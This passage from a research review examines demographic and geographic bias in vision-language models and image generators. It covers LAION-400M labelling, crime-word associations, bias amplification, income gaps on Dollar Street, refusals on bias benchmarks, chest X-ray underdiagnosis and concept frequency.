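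This makes the training labels cleaner, but it also favours people whose appearance matches what the models associate with each group. Of a million boxes that the search produced for each group, the models confirmed 33.5% for "Black" and 2.7% for "Latino". The classifier may have learned only a narrow range of Latino appearances. Its accuracy on held-out boxes (97% for gender and 87% for race and ethnicity) is also inflated, because those boxes passed through the same selection. The gender classifier was 95% accurate on people labelled by Garcia and colleagues' crowd workers.

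A better check of the race labels used 648 images and two human annotators. Girrbach and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. Between the classifier and a human, the average was 0.638. Between the two humans it was 0.654. If two annotators used eight labels equally often, they would agree by chance on one image in eight, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of the images. So the classifier disagreed with a person about as often as the two people disagreed with each other, and mostly over the same groups. Both had trouble separating White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and East Asian from Southeast Asian people.

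This is reasonable evidence that the software reproduces human impressions of race, but those impressions are guesses, and so are the gender labels. Girrbach and colleagues left out non-binary people because the models rarely use that label and a person's appearance would not reveal whether it applies, so their counts don't show how the dataset represents non-binary people.

The counts for smaller groups are also less reliable than the kappa suggests, because the annotators saw roughly equal numbers from each group, while most people in the full dataset are White. Suppose 60% are White and 2% are Middle Eastern. If the classifier labelled 1% of the White people and 90% of the Middle Eastern people as Middle Eastern, a quarter of the people with that label would be White.

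### What the labels show

About 42% of the boxes contain men and 35% contain women, and most of the rest are unclear. Men make up about 55% of the people with a gender label, compared with 64% in Conceptual Captions. White people fill about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so White people fill over half of the boxes that do. The true share may be higher, because in tests the classifier marked White people as "unclear" more often than others.

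Girrbach and colleagues ran the same labelling on CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a similar make-up. Their result on make-up is therefore less likely to be specific to one dataset, but they did not repeat the comparison with models on CC12M.

They also counted country names in the captions. China came first with 1.78 million mentions, but under a quarter of those images showed a person, compared with 36% for the United States. Some of the captions may use "china" to mean porcelain. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia were mentioned less often than their populations would suggest, partly because LAION-400M focuses on English captions.

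To study association bias, they searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "suspect" and "fraud", and asked who was in the pictures. Their measure is the relative change in a group's share:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in images with crime words}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the whole dataset}}-1.$$

Girrbach and colleagues report how much each group's share of labelled people changes when the caption contains a crime word, relative to its share in general. The share rose by 206% for Middle Eastern people, 57% for men and 51% for Black people, and fell by 22% for both White and East Asian people. As a hypothetical example, a 206% increase would take a group from 50 in every 1,000 labelled people to 153 in every 1,000, since $153/50-1=2.06$.

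A group's share can rise sharply and still be a small part of the total. If White people were 600 in every 1,000 in general, a fall of 22% would leave 468, still three times as many as the 153 Middle Eastern people. The largest possible increase also depends on a group's initial share. Men are a little over half of the people with a gender label, so their share could not double, while a group that starts at 5% could grow twentyfold. The 57% increase for men implies that they make up more than four-fifths of the people in these pictures. Men also commit most recorded crime, so even a faithful sample of the world would show some increase.

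The crime words are weak evidence of what the person in the picture has done. A caption that contains "prosecution" may accompany a photograph of a lawyer, and the list includes "battery", which web pages probably use more often for phones than for assaults. A contrastive model learns to match the face with the word either way.

Errors in the race labels could make the Middle Eastern figure too high or too low. Random mistakes would mix White people into the group and make the association look weaker than it is. But the images given to the classifier include clothing and some background, and if it is more likely to label someone Middle Eastern in a picture of soldiers or an arrest, the association would look too strong. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that the gender classifier relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. An increase of 206% is probably too large to come from such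 errors alone, though the exact figure is less reliable than its direction.

Caption sentiment follows the same pattern. A word-based sentiment tool rated 33% of the non-neutral captions for men as negative and 21% of those for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any group. But captions for women were more often hateful than those for men, by the measure that Birhane and colleagues had used.

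Girrbach and colleagues then had a generative model describe every person and looked for topics that appeared unusually often with each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, markets and food for Southeast Asian people, and general topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers for White people. The method is rough. For example, it linked Southeast Asian people with the programming language Java, apparently because of the Indonesian island.

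### From the dataset to the model

To test whether models repeat the data's gender associations, Girrbach and colleagues used two published lists of words for people and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They kept the 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second that occurred in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only men or only women and calculated the share showing women. If "sailor" occurred with 900 pictures of men and 100 of women, its share would be 10%.

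For CLIP, they used the embedding association test reduced to a single word. They took the word's average cosine similarity to pictures of women, subtracted its average similarity to pictures of men, and divided the difference by the spread of its similarities across all the pictures. They also prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, with "A picture of a sailor" and similar prompts for the other words. They aimed for 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women.

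They then drew the best straight line through the points, with each word's share in the data on one axis and the model's leaning on the other. The fit of the line is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (m_c-\hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c-\bar m)^2},$$

where $m_c$ is the model's leaning for a word, $\hat m_c$ is what the line predicts and $\bar m$ is the average over all words. For the CLIP model they describe in most detail, $R^2$ was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 on the longer word list, depending on which photographs of men and women they used. It was highest with photographs from LAION-400M itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 0.64 and 0.63. A curve in place of the line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

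### What "60 to 70% predicted" means

Suppose someone has to guess how strongly CLIP associates each of the 2,261 words with women. If they used the line to predict this from how often each word appears with women in LAION-400M, the sum of their squared errors would be 60 to 70% lower than if they guessed the average every time. The typical error, which is not squared, would fall by less. At an $R^2$ of 0.64, it would be $\sqrt{1-0.64}=0.6$ times as large, a 40% reduction.

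$R^2$ measures how closely the points fit a line, not the line's slope or height, so the result does not mean that the model is 60 to 70% as biased as its data. For example, suppose women make up 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the training pictures for four occupations, and an image generator halves each share, to 5%, 20%, 30% and 45%. The points lie exactly on a line, so $R^2$ is 1, but the generator shows mostly men even for the occupation whose training pictures were 90% women. The result also does not mean that balancing the data would remove 60 to 70% of the bias.

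Something like this seems to happen in practice. Girrbach and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion generates mainly men for many words that appear mainly with women in the data. CLIP also tends to place words that appear equally often with men and women closer to men. Part of each model's leaning is therefore a general shift towards men, which the figure of 60 to 70% does not capture.

The fit also depends on including a wide range of words, from those that occur almost entirely with men to those that occur almost entirely with women. It was poor, though still positive, among 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how CLIP treats "thief" compared with "fraud".

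### Correlation without a change to the data

Girrbach and colleagues did not alter LAION-400M and train a new model, so the fit could have other causes. The most plausible is that gender patterns are much the same across the web. The behaviour of a model trained on another large crawl would then also correlate with LAION-400M's counts, even if that crawl contained no LAION images. Stable Diffusion is an example. The counts predicted its behaviour about as well as they predicted CLIP's, although developers trained those versions on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, and the text encoder came from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

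This means the study can't show how much of the bias comes from the particular counts in LAION-400M, or how much changing them would remove. Running the same test on models trained on quite different data would have helped. If the LAION-400M counts predicted those models' bias nearly as well, most of the fit would reflect the web in general. Either way, the models' gender associations would be hard to explain if they weren't learned from web data.

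Shared labelling errors may also inflate the fit a little. InternVL3-2B, one of the models that labelled the gender classifier's training examples, also labelled the gender of people in the generated pictures. If it tends to label anyone in a nurse's uniform as a woman, the same error would affect both sides of the comparison. The high agreement with humans on gender suggests that this effect is small.

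Girrbach and colleagues also note that counting direct co-occurrence misses words that pick up a gender association indirectly. "Stethoscope" might lean towards women because it often appears in captions with "nurse", even if few captions for pictures of women include it. They attribute the unpredicted part of the bias to such indirect effects, non-linear learning or amplification by the model, but did not measure how much each contributes. The abstract listed with their conference paper describes the bias as "linearly explained" by the data, while another version uses "predicts", which fits the evidence better.

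The test for race was inconclusive because too few words occurred often enough with people who were not White. The increases of 51% and 206% for crime words therefore describe only the dataset. The study doesn't show whether CLIP learns these associations as it does the gender associations.

### Do image generators exaggerate their data?

A model might also make an imbalance worse than it found it, which researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this for 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification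 is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated pictures. The gap from an even split grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, so $A$ is 15. Across all occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the imbalance by an average of 12.57 points.

But about 60% of the captions stated a gender, while the prompts never did. The captions also show reporting bias. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of those showing men. For engineers, 40% of the training pictures with a gender word in the caption showed women, compared with only 10% of those without one. The engineer prompt, which had no gender word, also produced 10% women, so the model did not amplify the imbalance found in captions that resembled the prompt.

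Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations with captions that were more and more like the prompts.

| Training captions and prompts compared | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest wording and no gender words | 4.35 |
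| Training captions reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

Wording affects more than gender, because a short prompt can produce images of a different kind of person than the training captions describe. Training captions containing "president" included heads of companies and sports clubs, but the prompt mostly produced images that looked like American heads of state.

The amplification in the last row of the table is small partly because some captions state a gender, and a model that reads "female mechanic" will naturally draw a woman. With only the reused captions that had no gender word, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. In the fourth row, amplification is about two-thirds lower than the original 12.57 points. The remaining amplification varied between prompts, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

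However, the formula can hide a general shift towards men. Such a shift moves male-dominated occupations further from an even split and female-dominated ones closer to it, so the two changes partly cancel in the average. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training data and the generated pictures. Girrbach and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion departed most clearly from the data in such cases. The low figures are good evidence that the model doesn't simply exaggerate every imbalance, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the data faithfully.

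Other studies use the workforce as the baseline, which doesn't isolate the model's effect because the training data may already differ from the workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with US employment figures. On average, women's share of the generated images was 27 percentage points below their share of the jobs for version 1.5, and 20 points below for the later version 3 Medium. Women are 48% of scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated ones. The shortfall was larger in occupations that people associate with women, at 41 points for version 1.5, which again looks like a shift towards men rather than an exaggerated stereotype. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that in occupations where most workers are women, Stable Diffusion models more often reduced that majority, while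 Flux, a newer family of generators, more often increased it.

This affects what a curator should change, even though the output is just as lopsided for someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men in ten pictures. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of engineers. Women make up 40% of the 500 whose captions include a gender word and 10% of the 500 whose captions don't. Adding 500 pictures captioned "female engineer" would bring women to exactly half of the total. But men would still make up 90% of the pictures without a gender word in the caption, and those captions are the ones that resemble the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like what users type, but they did not train a model to test whether this helps.

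## Tests of finished models on different people, places and medical images

Anyone who can run a model can compare its performance across groups, even if its developer keeps the training data private. These tests measure the gap between groups, but they do not show whether it comes from the training data, the test photographs or the labels, as in the earlier example of stoves in Burundi. Further training after the web data can also widen or narrow the gap. A few studies are designed to rule out one or two of these explanations.

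### Household income and world region

Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 photographs taken in homes in 63 countries. Each photograph has a topic, such as "toothbrush" or "get water", and the household's monthly income, which ranges from $27 to $19,671 per adult after adjusting for local prices. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used it to test OpenAI's CLIP in *Bridging the Digital Divide*. For each topic, they ranked every photograph in the collection by its similarity to a text such as "This is a photo of a toilet". They then selected as many of the top-ranked photographs as the topic had, so for a topic with 200 photographs they selected the top 200. An income group's recall is the share of its own photographs of the topic that were selected.

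CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs in the poorest quarter, which came from homes with incomes of up to $195 a month. Its recall for toilet paper was 7.3% in the poorest quarter, 36.7% in the second, 69.9% in the third and 86.5% in the richest. Of the 199 topics with photographs from all four income groups, 137 showed a similar pattern.

The toilet paper figures partly reflect how the photographs were labelled. In poorer homes, some photographs labelled "toilet paper" show grass, leaves or newspaper, which a person looking for pictures of toilet paper might also reject. Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could be expected to do poorly on such examples. Loose matching can also raise the scores for poorer homes. Some "get water" photographs scored well, apparently because a lake or puddle was visible, whether or not CLIP recognised that someone was fetching water.

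The average similarity between a photograph and its label was 0.233 in the poorest quarter and 0.256 in the richest. Even a small difference can affect which pairs are kept, because CLIP-score filtering drops every pair below a fixed threshold. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2025) point out in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* that LAION-5B's builders filtered it with the same version of CLIP. A picture of a stove in a poor home is therefore more likely to be dropped than one in a rich home with an equally good caption, which can leave later models with fewer pictures of poor homes to train on.

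Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) reduced differences in picture quality by commissioning new photographs for *GeoDE*. More than 4,500 paid workers in six world regions took 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object. They had instructions to photograph each object in good light, unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the frame. The researchers then tested whether CLIP could pick the right name for each object from the 40.

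| Region | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% |
| Central and South America | 84.4% |
| West Asia | 84.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 79.9% |
| Africa | 78.7% |

With about 10,000 photographs per region, a gap of seven points is far too large to be due to chance. The gap was much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. Ramaswamy and colleagues also divided the photographs into six random groups, 500 times, to see how much accuracy would vary without any effect of region. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results.

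Labels remain a problem even here. Workers sent in too few images of stoves until the researchers explained that the word covered any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. CLIP may also have failed to match "stove" with induction plates, which would lower its score where they are common. CLIP scored lowest overall on "dustbin", at 37.3%, but the possible answers also included "waste container".

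The gap in GeoDE is much smaller than the one in Dollar Street, but the two are hard to compare. In GeoDE the model picks one name out of 40, which is easier than ranking a photograph above tens of thousands of others, as in Dollar Street. GeoDE also groups photographs by region. The workers who took them all had a suitable phone, so the dataset probably includes few of the poorest homes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues provide some evidence that missing examples contribute to such gaps. They added GeoDE photographs to the ImageNet pictures used to train a simpler image classifier, and report improvements of 20.9% on other GeoDE photographs and 9.0% on Dollar Street. The Dollar Street result is more convincing because different people took those photographs for a different purpose. However, the classifier learned from labelled images, not web captions.

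Better models do not necessarily narrow the gap between richer and poorer homes. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict which image models will perform best on unfamiliar data. On Dollar Street, the models it predicted would do best were more accurate for every income group, but accuracy improved more for higher-income homes. The test used only 1,600 photographs, from homes with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out all of the poorest quarter in the study by Nwatu and colleagues.

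### Naming the place in the prompt

In 2025, Nwatu and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt could close the income gap without retraining. They used a contrastive model that combines SigLIP's image encoder with a text encoder for 201 languages. They either translated each prompt into a main language of the photograph's country or added a phrase such as "from Cameroon" or "from a poor country" to the English version. The table gives average recall in per cent for each quarter of the photographs.

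| Prompt | Poorest | Lower middle | Upper middle | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22 | 36 | 46 | 44 |
| Translated | 20 | 31 | 38 | 36 |
| English, "from a poor country" or similar | 30 | 34 | 33 | 28 |
| English, naming a low-income country | 31 | 31 | 26 | 22 |

Wording such as "from a poor country" slightly reversed the 21-point gap in recall between the richest and poorest quarters of homes. But recall rose by only 7 points for the poorest homes and fell by 16 for the richest, so more than two-thirds of the change came from worse results for the richest. This is partly because the test gives each topic a fixed number of places at the top of the ranking, so a phrase that moves some photographs up pushes others out.

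Adding the country's own name worked better for lower-income photographs, raising their average recall from 29.5% to 41.2% across 42 countries. The names of other countries on the same continent often did not help. Asian country names lowered recall by 2.2 points on average for lower-income photographs from Asia, though African country names raised it by 9.4 points for those from Africa. The model may therefore have been sorting photographs partly by where they seemed to come from. That is useful to someone searching for pictures of Cameroonian stoves to add to a dataset, but less useful for an application that receives a photograph without its location.

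Translation lowered recall for lower-income photographs in 35 of 39 countries. In the other four, the gain was at most 1.5 points. Software produced the translations, and the model had probably learned less from most of these languages than from English, so the result is weak evidence about training on web pages from around the world. In 24 countries, some other language beat English, but it was usually one that people there do not speak. With 28 languages to choose from, the best will sometimes beat English by chance.

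### Gender gaps and self-reported labels

*Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023), an early test of gender gaps, examined how well models classify, locate and outline objects in pictures with people. Every model did better on some objects when the person looked like a man and on others when the person looked like a woman. An average over many objects can hide these gaps because they cancel out. In an invented example, a model finds skateboards ten points more often beside men and handbags ten points more often beside women, so its average gap is zero even though it performs unequally on both objects.

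Hall and colleagues also found gender differences in how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. These differences followed gender associations found in word embeddings, which suggests the text side of these models contributes to them. But the images could produce a similar pattern if photographs and written text share stereotypes.

These comparisons rely on someone guessing each person's gender from a picture. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative, Sony AI's FHIBE dataset. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, it has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who were told about the project and its risks before consenting. Nature Asia reports that the team compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and that FHIBE contains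 more information supplied by the participants.

Self-reported labels remove one source of error from comparisons between groups, but small samples remain a problem. FHIBE has an average of about 25 people per country or region, too few to compare, say, older women in two countries precisely. The team found the dataset difficult and expensive to make, which helps to explain why most tests still rely on guessed labels.

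### Bias tests that models refuse to answer

Generative models can show bias in what they write about a person, even when no answer is right or wrong. For *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated 46,848 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and paired them with questions to make 128,342 test items. The items covered nine categories of bias, including age, disability, race and religion, plus two combinations, such as race with gender. The multiple-choice questions included "Is it suitable for the person in the picture to ...?" In most open questions, the model had to continue a story about the person.

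Wang and colleagues rated the stories with software that scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They averaged the scores for each group, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest. For example, averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 would give a gap of 0.3. This gap can't be negative, and it tends to grow with the number of groups even if the groups differ only by chance.

The generated pictures are unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data, and the researchers could request the same scene with people of different races. But the word "African" in a prompt may also change the person's clothes, background or apparent wealth, so differences between stories could come from the image generator's stereotypes. The researchers also asked for stories with "a certain emotional tendency", because most models only described the picture when the request was more neutral. The test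 is therefore better at showing what a model can write when asked for emotion than what it usually writes.

Questions about the person in a picture have since become less useful for measuring bias, because many models decline to answer them. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four older bias tests. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Three open-weight models refused between 35% and 94%. A refusal rate of 97% leaves nine answers out of 300 to analyse, and a model that refused every prompt would show no difference between groups.

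Hirota and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to zero by setting tasks that don't require the user's photograph. They attached a photograph of a face with the note "I've attached my photo", then asked the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer an exam question. The results should therefore not depend on the user's apparent gender or race. The researchers tested 20 models and scored each from 0 (no bias) to 100, with higher scores when the characters' jobs, the technical language in the explanations or the accuracy of the exam answers differed more between groups. The table averages the scores for gender and race.

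| Task | 16 open models | 4 proprietary models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about an imaginary person | 29.3 | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Explanation of a term | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Exam question | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

GPT-4o more often made characters in its stories mechanics when the user looked like a man and nurses when the user looked like a woman. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to explain physics terms in harder language to users who looked White.

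The story scores are high enough to be a concern. Even an unbiased model would not score exactly zero, though, because a job that appears in only four stories will often split unevenly between men and women by chance. Chance may also explain much of the small scores for explanations, since each term had only 100 photographs per group. On exam questions, more capable models showed smaller gaps, but a model that answers nearly every question correctly cannot have a large gap. A low score on one task hardly predicted a low score on another (correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21).

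It is unclear why the proprietary models did better on stories. Model size had no consistent effect. Safety training doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Google's Gemma 3 models had such training and often scored worse than models whose developers reported none. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies reduce bias by monitoring and updating their models after release, but did not test this. They could not separate the effects of web data and later training because most developers do not disclose enough about either. A model could also have learned to link women with nursing from text alone, and used the photograph only to infer the user's apparent gender.

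### Familiar things with one detail changed

A model can also fail on very common things if it relies on what it learned about them in training, whereas Let It Wag! tests rare concepts. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on pictures of well-known things with one detail changed, such as a dog with a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the ordinary version.

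The 17% is an average over seven kinds of picture, including optical illusions. The questions about illusions were yes-or-no, and the models scored about 51% on them, roughly what guessing would give. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4%. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, the models scored only 2.1%.

Some of the pictures were hard. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, and a logo on a car may take up only a small part of the picture. But if difficulty were the only cause, the models would have given a variety of wrong numbers, and most of their answers were the familiar one. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, average accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35%. Recognising a whole shoe therefore seems to make models more likely to answer "three stripes", though removing the background also makes the stripes easier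 to find.

They also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time, though traces of the editing software may have helped it. This suggests that the encoder captured the extra leg but the language part of the model didn't use that information. If so, giving the image encoder more balanced pictures would not remove the error. Among the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, the larger ones tended to be less accurate and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

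All these models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, which did similarly badly, date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer models. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that such errors had become harder to provoke in stronger models, at least when the conflict between words and picture is simple. Their own experiments used five fairly small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

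Fang and colleagues gave each model a picture and a sentence with a missing word. In their main example, the sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The researchers first measured how strongly the words alone favoured a wrong answer:

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\text{volleyball}\mid\text{sentence})}{P(\text{volleyball}\mid\text{sentence})+P(\text{soccer}\mid\text{sentence})}.$$

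If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02 before it receives the picture, $p_{\text{ling}}$ is about 0.97. The researchers then asked separate questions to find out where the model went wrong: "Is someone playing soccer?", "Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball?" and "Are the women playing volleyball?"

They compared cases in which the model kept its wrong guess after seeing the picture with cases in which it corrected the guess. When the model kept the wrong guess, its accuracy was about 10 points lower on whether soccer was present, 11 points lower on who was playing what, and 34 points lower on rejecting false statements such as "the women are playing volleyball". Gemma 3 4B, for example, rejected the false statements in only 16% of the cases in which it kept the wrong guess, compared with 60% of those in which it corrected it. The right answer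 was always "no" for the false statements and "yes" for the other questions. A tendency to answer "yes" may therefore explain some of the low scores, but it less easily explains the difference between the two sets of cases.

The models occasionally chose the wrong word even when they answered all the separate questions correctly. In such cases, with a $p_{\text{ling}}$ of 0.99 or more, they still chose the right word 90% to 96% of the time, which was 2 to 8 points less often than with weaker expectations. Small changes in wording could also correct an answer, such as changing holding a mushroom "up to her" to holding it "in front of her". Fang and colleagues selected sentence pairs like this one to show that the effect can happen, and say that the pairs don't establish the model's expectations as its only cause. Most errors seem to arise earlier, when a model accepts a plausible statement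 that the picture contradicts.

### Missed diagnoses

In medicine, a gap between groups can mean that sick people from one group are more often told that they are well. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined models that detect diseases in chest X-rays without training on labelled examples. The underdiagnosis rate for a group $g$ is the share of its members with a disease ($Y=1$) whom the model labels as not having it ($\hat Y=0$):

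$$U_g=\Pr(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,\,Z=g).$$

If a model misses 30 of 100 pneumonia cases in women and 20 of 100 in men, the gap is ten percentage points. Equalized odds requires this gap to be zero.

The 2024 preprint of the same study compared the model with board-certified radiologists on three conditions, and the model's gap between groups was significantly larger than the radiologists' on all three. This makes it less likely that the gap arises just because some groups' X-rays are harder to read, since that should have affected the radiologists too. It doesn't rule out a cause that affects only software, such as differences between scanners. The researchers also tried naming the group in the prompt, as in "Does this female patient have Pneumonia?" This reduced the gaps for lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

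*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) cites work in which neural networks predicted patients' self-reported race from medical images. Human experts could not see race in those images, and nobody has explained how the networks did it. The paper also cites work that found at least 29 sources of bias in medical imaging. Collecting more X-rays from a group on which a model performs poorly would address only some of them.

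Another way to rule out differences between images is to change only the patient's description in each case. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) did this with 286 cases, each in eight versions that combined four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 123,552 responses in total. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed between groups in ten statistically significant comparisons, four of which showed lower accuracy for Black patients. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, no difference was significant.

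Every group had the same images, so differences in image quality can't explain these results. But the test measures how the words for a group affect a model's answers, not how well it interprets images of that group's members. With many comparisons, a few of the ten differences may be due to chance. Finding no significant differences with the other prompt doesn't establish that the groups received equally accurate diagnoses.

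### Rare findings in CT scans

Rare diseases present a similar problem to rare concepts on the web, and researchers can choose which scans to train on. Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, trained contrastive models on three-dimensional abdominal CT scans and the radiologists' reports on them. They had a pool of 35,000 pairs from two institutions and a reference set of about 5,000 pairs of high quality. They ranked the scans in the pool by their resemblance to scans in the reference set, ranked the reports in the same way, and combined the two ranks:

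$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{image}}}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{text}}}.$$

A pair that ranks tenth on both the image and text lists scores 0.029, while one that ranks first on the image list but is missing from the text list scores 0.016. The method therefore favours pairs whose image and text both rank well.

A model trained on the best 4,500 pairs detected 30 findings about as well as one trained on all of the roughly 15,000 training pairs from the main institution. Their F1 scores, which combine missed findings and false alarms, were 0.742 and 0.741. Choosing 4,500 pairs at random from the same pool gave 0.648, and CLIP-score filtering gave 0.622. Scores from a CLIP model trained on web pictures are probably a poor measure of whether a scan matches a radiologist's report. The reference set came from the same institution as the test scans, which favours the new method. On scans from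 an institution not used in training, the model trained on the best pairs scored 0.700 and the one trained on the full dataset scored 0.689, a difference within the margin of error.

Curation also appeared to weaken the link between how common a finding was in the training data and how well the model detected it. Across the 30 findings, the correlation was 0.35 for the full dataset and −0.16 for the curated one. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few findings. The 95% intervals overlap, running from about −0.01 to 0.63 for the full dataset and from −0.49 to 0.21 for the curated one, and Patsatzi and colleagues call this analysis descriptive. Two other curated models gave a similar result, with correlations of −0.09. But besides having different frequencies of findings, the curated dataset was smaller than the full one and included scans from the second institution.

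The selected scans contained a larger share of some rare findings, even though the method never used disease labels. When Patsatzi and colleagues rebalanced the diseases in the reference set, the overall F1 score fell by 10% to 14%, and the average for the ten rarest findings fell by 8% to 10%. They suspect that searching for similar scans doesn't carry the balance of the reference set over to the selected scans. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test training on balanced data.

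## Concept frequency in the data and accuracy in the model

If a shortage of training pictures causes a model's failures, the model should do worst on the things that appear least often in its data. Udandarao and colleagues tested this for their 4,029 concepts with five datasets and 34 models, of which ten were versions of CLIP and 24 generate images from text. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples of a concept grew tenfold. The pattern is very regular, but it is a correlation, and rare things differ from common ones in other ways.

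### Counting a concept

The concepts came from 27 existing tests. Some were class names, such as "tench" (a freshwater fish) and "brushing teeth". Others were nouns in the captions or prompts of tests for image search and image generation.

Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts in captions by reducing every word to its dictionary form and recording which captions contained each concept. When a concept's name had several words, they counted captions that contained all of them, in any order, so "a snake on the path at night" would count towards "night snake", a species of snake. To count concepts in images, they used RAM++, software that estimates the probability that each concept on a list is in a picture. They accepted only probabilities above 0.7, which reduces false matches but misses many real appearances.

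Their main count is the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept. The blogger's photograph of a banana stall would not count towards "banana" if its alt text were "our second day in Kampala". Counting only captions or only images gave similar results.

### Equal steps for tenfold increases

If $f$ is the number of matching pairs, the relation is

$$\text{accuracy}=a+b\log_{10} f.$$

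In an invented example, $a$ and $b$ are both 10 percentage points. The model then recognises a concept with 1,000 pairs 40% of the time, one with 10,000 pairs 50% of the time and one with 100,000 pairs 60% of the time. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 more pairs and the second takes 90,000. The paper's title refers to this as "exponential data". The line can't continue forever, since in this example it reaches 100% at a billion pairs.

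The real steps vary between datasets. This table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of three CLIP models with the same design (ViT-B/16, a fairly small image encoder), grouped by how often the concept appeared in each model's training data.

| Training data | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (3 million) | 4 | 12 | 17 | 27 | 39 |
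| CC12M (12 million) | 16 | 26 | 32 | 46 | 57 |
| LAION-400M | 52 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

From the second column of figures to the last, a tenfold increase in concept frequency goes with a gain in accuracy of about ten points for CC12M but only six for LAION-400M. The LAION-400M model scored 52% on concepts for which the count found no matching pairs. Either the count missed many examples or the model learned these concepts from related ones. Udandarao and colleagues suspected that the count had missed examples, and left such concepts out of their main plots.

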